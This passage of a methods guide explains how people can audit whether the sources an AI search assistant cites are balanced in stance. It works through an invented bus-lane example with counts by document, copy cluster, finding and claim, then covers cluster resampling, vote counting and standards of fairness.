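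| Which arguments are missing from the cited sources? | Claims |
| How does the evidence divide, and does the assistant's selection divide the same way? | Findings |

Counting documents is enough for an audit of which sources assistants link to. Yang describes such an audit by Li and Sinnamon (2024), who collected over 1,000 answers to 48 questions of public interest from three assistants. American commercial and news sites dominated the cited sources. Tracing those pages to studies would have added little, because the result concerns which publishers the assistants cite most. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) also uses the source page as its unit, measuring how often assistants select a page and how much it shapes the answer. It does not assess whether each statement has support.

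Errors arise when an auditor counts one unit and draws a conclusion about another. If 75% of an assistant's links support bus lanes, the share of the underlying evidence that supports them may be different. Copy clusters are mostly a step towards counting findings, since people seldom want to know how many different texts there are.

### The order of the work

The auditor should make every decision that could favour one side before seeing what the assistant cited. Cochrane asks the same of systematic reviewers, who set up their comparisons at the protocol stage and only later summarise the studies. For a citation audit, a workable order is:

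1. Write down the question, the stated answer, the unit and the rules for merging documents.
2. Put the question to the assistant several times, retrieve the reference corpus in the same few days, and save the text of every page.
3. Combine both collections in one file, shuffle it, and hide which documents the assistant cited.
4. Find the copy clusters, extract the claims and trace them to studies.
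5. Have two people label the stance of each unit independently, and settle disagreements by a rule fixed in step 1.
6. Restore the information about which documents the assistant cited, and calculate the stance mixes.
7. Repeat the calculation with the doubtful groupings changed.

Saving the pages guards against later edits. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) checked for edits by comparing checksums, which are short codes that change whenever a page's text does. Most pages stayed the same, so the variation in citations between runs came mainly from the assistants.

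An auditor has to treat both collections the same way at every step. One who reads eight cited pages closely but skims sixty corpus pages will notice more qualifications in the cited set, and that difference in care will look like a stance gap.

The labellers shouldn't know which pages the assistant cited, because someone who expects bias may read an ambiguous page to fit that expectation. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how the presentation of documents affects which ones an assistant cites, explicitly includes blinding in its instructions for labelling evidence. Li, Higgins and Deeks advise against blinding systematic reviewers to details such as a report's authors, since there is little evidence that blinding changes the reviewers' decisions. That might hold for citation audits too, but hiding one column of a shuffled file takes almost no effort.

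Having two labellers matters more. Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently, and Li, Higgins and Deeks mention a check that found extraction errors in 20 of 34 reviews. They also warn that labellers forget the rules over time and start to apply them differently. This drift affects both collections about equally if they are shuffled into one file, but not if one person labels the whole corpus first and the cited set a week later.

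Unreadable pages need the same treatment. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, 16.2% of the cited sources could not be fetched, partly because some were videos or images. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues lost about 15% of addresses to paywalls and missing pages. If the reference corpus comes from a database of full texts, such losses affect only the cited set. The auditor should use the same retrieval tool for both collections and report the losses in each.

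### A worked comparison

Suppose the audited question is whether bus lanes shorten bus journeys, and the stated answer is that they do. Ten teams have each measured journeys in a different city. Two of their studies, A and F, were trials of temporary lanes that attracted press coverage. The reference corpus has 60 documents, and the assistant cites eight of them.

| Study | Stance | Reprints of one wire story | Reworded press-release stories | Papers | Cited by the assistant |
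|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supports | 24 | 6 | 4 | Wire story, press-release story, paper |
| B | Supports | 0 | 0 | 3 | One paper |
| C | Supports | 0 | 0 | 1 | The paper |
| D | Supports | 0 | 0 | 1 | The paper |
| E | Supports | 0 | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| F | Opposes | 8 | 0 | 2 | Wire story, paper |
| G | Opposes | 0 | 0 | 3 | Nothing |
| H | Opposes | 0 | 0 | 3 | Nothing |
| I | Opposes | 0 | 0 | 2 | Nothing |
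| J | Opposes | 0 | 0 | 2 | Nothing |

By document, the corpus has 40 supporting items and 20 opposing ones, while the cited set has six and two.

To count copy clusters, the auditor merges the 24 reprints about trial A into one. Text matching leaves the six press-release stories separate because their wording differs, and the four papers are also separate, so trial A has 11 clusters. With six papers on B to E, the supporting side has 17. The opposing side has 13, made up of one cluster of reprints and two papers on F, plus ten papers on the other four studies. The cited set still has six supporting and two opposing clusters, because none of its documents are copies of each other.

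Counting findings treats each study as one unit, so the corpus has five findings on each side. The assistant's three documents on trial A count as one finding, and its two on F count as another. The cited set therefore has four supporting findings and one opposing finding.

Suppose the corpus contains three distinct supporting claims: average bus journeys become shorter, rush-hour journeys become shorter, and buses spend less time queuing at junctions. It also contains four opposing claims: average journeys don't change, evening journeys don't change, any saving disappears within a year, and when buses rejoin ordinary traffic, they lose the time they gained. The cited pages contain all three supporting claims but only the first opposing one.

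| Unit | Supporting share, cited set | Supporting share, corpus | Stance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 6 of 8 (75%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 8 points |
| Copy clusters | 6 of 8 (75%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 18 points |
| Findings | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 30 points |
| Claims | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 32 points |

All four gaps are correct. Someone who follows the assistant's links finds supporting pages only slightly more often than someone who opens pages from the corpus at random. But the assistant left out four of the five studies that found no saving and only one of the five that found a saving. It also left out three of the four opposing arguments. The assistant's developer could quote the first gap and a critic could quote the third, which is a good reason to choose the unit before calculating anything.

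The gap grows mainly because the corpus's supporting share changes. Trial A accounts for 34 of the 40 supporting documents, so counting it once lowers that share from 67% to 50%, while the cited set's share barely changes. In other cases the gap can shrink. If the assistant had cited only five reprints about trial A, its supporting share would be 100% by any unit. If the reprints in the corpus were also on the opposing side instead, the gap would be larger by document than by finding.

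### How much one answer can show

Counting findings leaves few units, and small numbers are often lopsided by chance. Suppose an assistant with no preference picked five of the ten findings at random. There are 252 ways to do this. In 25 of them, four of the findings are supporting, and in one of them all five are. The probability of four or more supporting findings is therefore

$$\frac{\binom{5}{4}\binom{5}{1}+\binom{5}{5}\binom{5}{0}}{\binom{10}{5}}=\frac{25+1}{252}\approx 10\%$$

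Four or more opposing findings are equally likely, so a neutral assistant would produce a mix at least this lopsided about a fifth of the time. A 30-point gap in one answer is a reason to look further, but it proves little.

The 10% also depends on how a neutral assistant is assumed to choose its sources. If it drew eight of the 60 documents at random, it would reach four or more supporting findings about 1% of the time, because studies C, D and E have one paper each and are easy to miss. If it drew eight of the 30 copy clusters instead, it would do so 9% of the time. A search engine that hides near-copies is probably closer to drawing from clusters, but outsiders can't check this.

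Averaging over more questions greatly reduces the effect of chance. When an assistant picks five of ten evenly divided findings at random, the gap has a standard deviation of about 17 points. The average over 30 unrelated questions of this kind has a standard deviation of about 3, so an average gap of 10 points would be hard to explain by chance. The auditor has to define the supporting side the same way for every question, for instance as the side that issues more press releases. Otherwise gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

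Repeating one question shows how stable the assistant's selection of sources is. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) notes that Grossman and colleagues found reduced consistency across repeated runs of AI search. But ten runs that keep citing the same trial don't provide ten pieces of evidence about how the assistant handles other disputes.

Even a large number of answers can leave wide margins of error. Sielinski, who works for a vendor in this field, sent 200 queries about running gear to OpenAI's SearchGPT. Tom's Guide received 9.5% of the citations (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World received 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%). An auditor should calculate an interval for the stance gap itself instead of comparing the two collections' separate intervals, because overlapping intervals don't prove that two shares are equal.

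### Resampling whole groups

The bootstrap is a common way to get such an interval. A program draws as many units at random as the collection contains, putting each one back after drawing it, so some units can appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the result from the drawn units, then repeats the draw and the calculation thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

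The program should draw whole studies, each with all its documents. If it draws single documents, it treats the 24 reprints about trial A as 24 separate observations, and the interval comes out far too narrow. When it draws whole studies, about a third of the redraws will contain nothing on trial A, and in those the supporting share of documents will typically be near a quarter instead of two-thirds. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, already resamples whole clusters this way.

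*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the same problem. It adds a term for every pair of items in the same group to the usual squared standard error. For a stance count, the result is very close to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c (k_c-n_c\,p)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of documents, $p$ is the supporting share of the whole collection, and group $c$ has $n_c$ documents, $k_c$ of them supporting. For the 60 documents in the bus lane corpus, grouped by study, the standard error of the supporting share rises from 6 percentage points to 23. If the documents within a group were no more alike than documents from different groups, it would stay at about 6.

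The correction isn't always so large. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research ideas by language models, using 1,200 pairs of proposals in 200 groups, each with shared background literature. Resampling whole groups widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27% and didn't change the ranking of the models. The invented case is more extreme because Trial A supplies over half of the documents.

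With only ten studies, neither method is reliable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against standard confidence intervals for fewer than a few hundred data points and describes how they fail with clustered questions. For a single question, printing the counts, "four of five" and "five of ten", is more honest than attaching a precise margin to them.

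An audit of many questions can resample the questions instead. Xiao and colleagues did this and kept all the searches on one question together, so that repeated runs of a question did not count as independent observations. Related questions, such as "Do bus lanes save time?" and "Should our city build a bus lane?", may lead to the same ten studies, and an auditor should then resample them as one group.

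An auditor may not know how broad to make the groups for resampling. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how language models respond to misleading text, first resampled 489 clusters of items that shared a source, then repeated the calculation with 132 broader dependency groups. An auditor can likewise resample single questions first, then groups of questions that share a study. If the interval includes zero only in the second calculation, the apparent bias may come from a few studies that affected many questions.

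### Groups with more than one stance

Grouping can put documents with different stances into one unit. A newspaper might print the wire story about trial A and add a paragraph in which a local shopkeeper disputes it. The shared text still supports the answer, so the copy cluster should keep that stance. The auditor can record the shopkeeper's objection in the count of claims.

A disagreement about the result itself is more serious. Suppose three of the four papers on trial A report shorter journeys, but the fourth finds no saving after allowing for a fall in traffic that year. If the auditor can't decide which analysis is better using the audit's criteria, the finding counts as undecided. The cited set then has 60% supporting, 20% opposing and 20% undecided findings, compared with 40%, 50% and 10% in the corpus. The assistant's excess of supporting findings falls from 30 to 20 percentage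 points, while its shortfall of opposing findings stays at 30.

Trial A needs the same label in both collections, even if the assistant cited only a paper that reports shorter journeys. A separate count of the papers within each disputed study can show that the assistant picked the favourable one, which a count of findings can't show because the label belongs to the finding.

### Stricter and looser grouping

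Some merges will remain uncertain, so the auditor can recalculate the mix with different rules. A strict rule merges two documents only if there is firm evidence that they share an origin, so it leaves more units. A loose rule also merges documents that probably share one. The table shows some of the possibilities for the bus lane case.

| Grouping | Cited set | Corpus | Stance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
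| Copy clusters, text matches only | 75% | 57% | 18 points |
| Copy clusters, with press-release stories on A merged into its wire story | 71% | 46% | 26 points |
| Findings, as first traced | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Findings, with B's three papers treated as three studies | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Findings, with C and D merged because they used the same data | 75% | 44% | 31 points |
| Findings, with G and H merged because they used the same data | 80% | 56% | 24 points |

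The gap by finding stays between 22 and 31 points, so none of these decisions alone explains it. The second row shows that if the seven stories about trial A all come from one press release, merging them raises the gap by cluster from 18 to 26 points and makes the opposing side the majority in the corpus. If sources are only partly dependent, the auditor can use the effective number of sources to count the group as more than one source but fewer than its full number.

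The same merging rule has to apply to both sides. C and D favour the stated answer, while G and H oppose it. If the evidence for merging each pair is equally good, an auditor who merged only one pair could move the gap by up to about six points, and readers would find that hard to spot in a published percentage.

A range like this reflects only uncertainty about grouping. Chance could still have produced four supporting findings out of five.

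### Counting findings is still vote counting

Treating each study as one vote, which medical reviewers call vote counting, ignores the study's size, its quality and the size of the effect it found. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, accept it only when reviewers can't pool the results properly. They also require that each study contribute one result and that its vote depend on the direction of the effect.

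Their invented example concerns satisfaction with midwife-led maternity care. Ten of the 12 trials with a known direction favour it, or 83% (95% confidence interval 55% to 95%). For four findings out of five, the same method gives an interval of 38% to 96%. Counting votes also hides differences in trial quality. In another version of the example, where an odds ratio of 1 means no difference, the three trials with the highest risk of bias have ratios between 1.58 and 2.27 in favour of midwife-led care, while the three with the lowest risk have ratios between 0.90 and 1.21. Most of the apparent benefit therefore comes from the weaker trials, but each of the six trials counts as one vote.

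McKenzie and Brennan reject counting studies by whether their results are statistically significant. If two cities both measure a saving of three minutes, but only the larger study's result is significant, this method treats identical results as different. It can also become less likely to detect a real effect as more studies appear, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate.

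If an auditor labels every non-significant result as undecided or opposing, small studies will appear to disagree with large ones. Suppose G and H each measured a small saving that wasn't significant, and the auditor labelled them as opposing because their papers reported "no effect". If the auditor labelled them by direction instead, the corpus would have seven supporting findings and three opposing ones, and the assistant's 80% would be only ten points above the corpus. The auditor should record the direction and significance of each result separately and show the mix for both.

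Study quality can also change the result. Suppose independent assessors judge only A, B and F to be sound, because the other teams timed too few journeys. The assistant cited all three. If only sound findings are counted, the supporting share is 67% in both collections and the gap is zero. The apparent preference for one side might have been a preference for better studies, though the assistant also cited C and D, which the assessors rejected. This check is fair only if the assessors apply criteria chosen in advance and don't know what the assistant cited.

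These objections show that a stance mix can't be used to decide whether bus lanes work. That requires pooling the measured savings and weighing the methods. The objections matter less for a citation audit, which checks whether the selected studies resemble the available ones. But if studies with one finding are cited at a higher rate than studies with another, auditors can't call the difference unfair until they have ruled out differences in quality between the cited and omitted studies.

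### Whether the shares should be proportional

Comparing the cited set with a reference corpus assumes that the assistant should present each side in proportion to its share of that corpus. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, applied a different standard to newspapers. They randomly sampled 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with whether humans contribute to warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they do and the view that natural variation explains it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, 6% presented only that contribution, and 6% emphasised doubts about it.

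Boykoff and Boykoff define bias as divergence from the scientific consensus, which they took mainly from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. By that definition, giving both views equal attention was biased. An assistant that cited these newspapers in proportion would have a stance gap of zero against a corpus of the same newspapers, but it would pass their false balance on to its users. Counting findings removes only part of the problem, since a poor study still gets the same weight as a good one.

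If an expert body has assessed a question, the auditor can also compare the cited set with that assessment, but only for the part of the dispute that evidence can settle. Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a problem, but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff mixed up scientific findings with what people ought to do about them. Their study also measured whether articles favoured mandatory action or a cautious, voluntary approach, a choice that depends partly on values. For political and social questions, Boykoff and Boykoff quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan's view that fairness means giving the best arguments on each side equal weight.

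The choice of standard can matter as much as the choice of unit. The invented assistant cites at least one source on each side, so it meets a standard that requires only that both sides appear. Under a standard of equal shares, its links are 25 points too favourable to bus lanes. Under a standard of proportional shares, the excess is 8 points when counting by document and 30 points when counting by finding.

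An assistant's citations can also match the corpus's proportions on average while many of its answers omit the opposing evidence. Suppose nine of ten findings support an answer and one opposes it, and an assistant cites a random five each time. Its supporting share is 100% in half of its answers and 80% in the other half, so the average is exactly 90%, but half of its users never learn that the opposing study exists. If that study is the largest of the ten, or the only one on a serious side effect, an auditor could reasonably require every answer to mention it. This would have to be a separate rule, because a stance mix can't specify which studies to cite.

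### What an audit should publish

Systematic reviewers have a reporting guideline for this kind of count, *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*, which covers vote counting by direction of effect. McKenzie and Brennan add that reviewers should always show the separate results in a table next to any summary. A citation audit can follow the same approach and publish:

- the exact questions, the stated answers, the dates, the version and settings of the assistant, and all its answers, including those without citations
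- the searches that produced the reference corpus, and the number of unreadable pages in each collection
- the rules for merging and labelling, with the date on which the auditor fixed them and any later changes
- a table that lists every document with its copy cluster, claims, study, finding and stance, along with the passage behind each label
- the labels of both people before they discussed their disagreements, and how they settled them
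- the numbers of supporting, opposing and undecided units in each collection, for every unit counted, as well as the percentages
- the results under stricter and looser grouping, and an interval based on whole questions if there are enough of them
- the standard of fairness that the auditor applied, and why it suits the question

The headline should name the unit. "The assistant's sources were 30 points too positive" leaves readers guessing whether it refers to links or evidence. "Four of the five studies behind the assistant's links found shorter journeys, compared with five of the ten in the corpus" is clearer and shows how small the numbers are.

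The table of documents is the most useful item on the list, because other people can use it to test the auditor's decisions. Someone who thinks C and D are separate studies, or a press-release story contains enough new reporting to count on its own, can change the relevant row and recalculate the gap. If copyright prevents the auditor from publishing the saved pages, the auditor can publish their addresses, checksums and short quotations, which will still let others check most of the labels.
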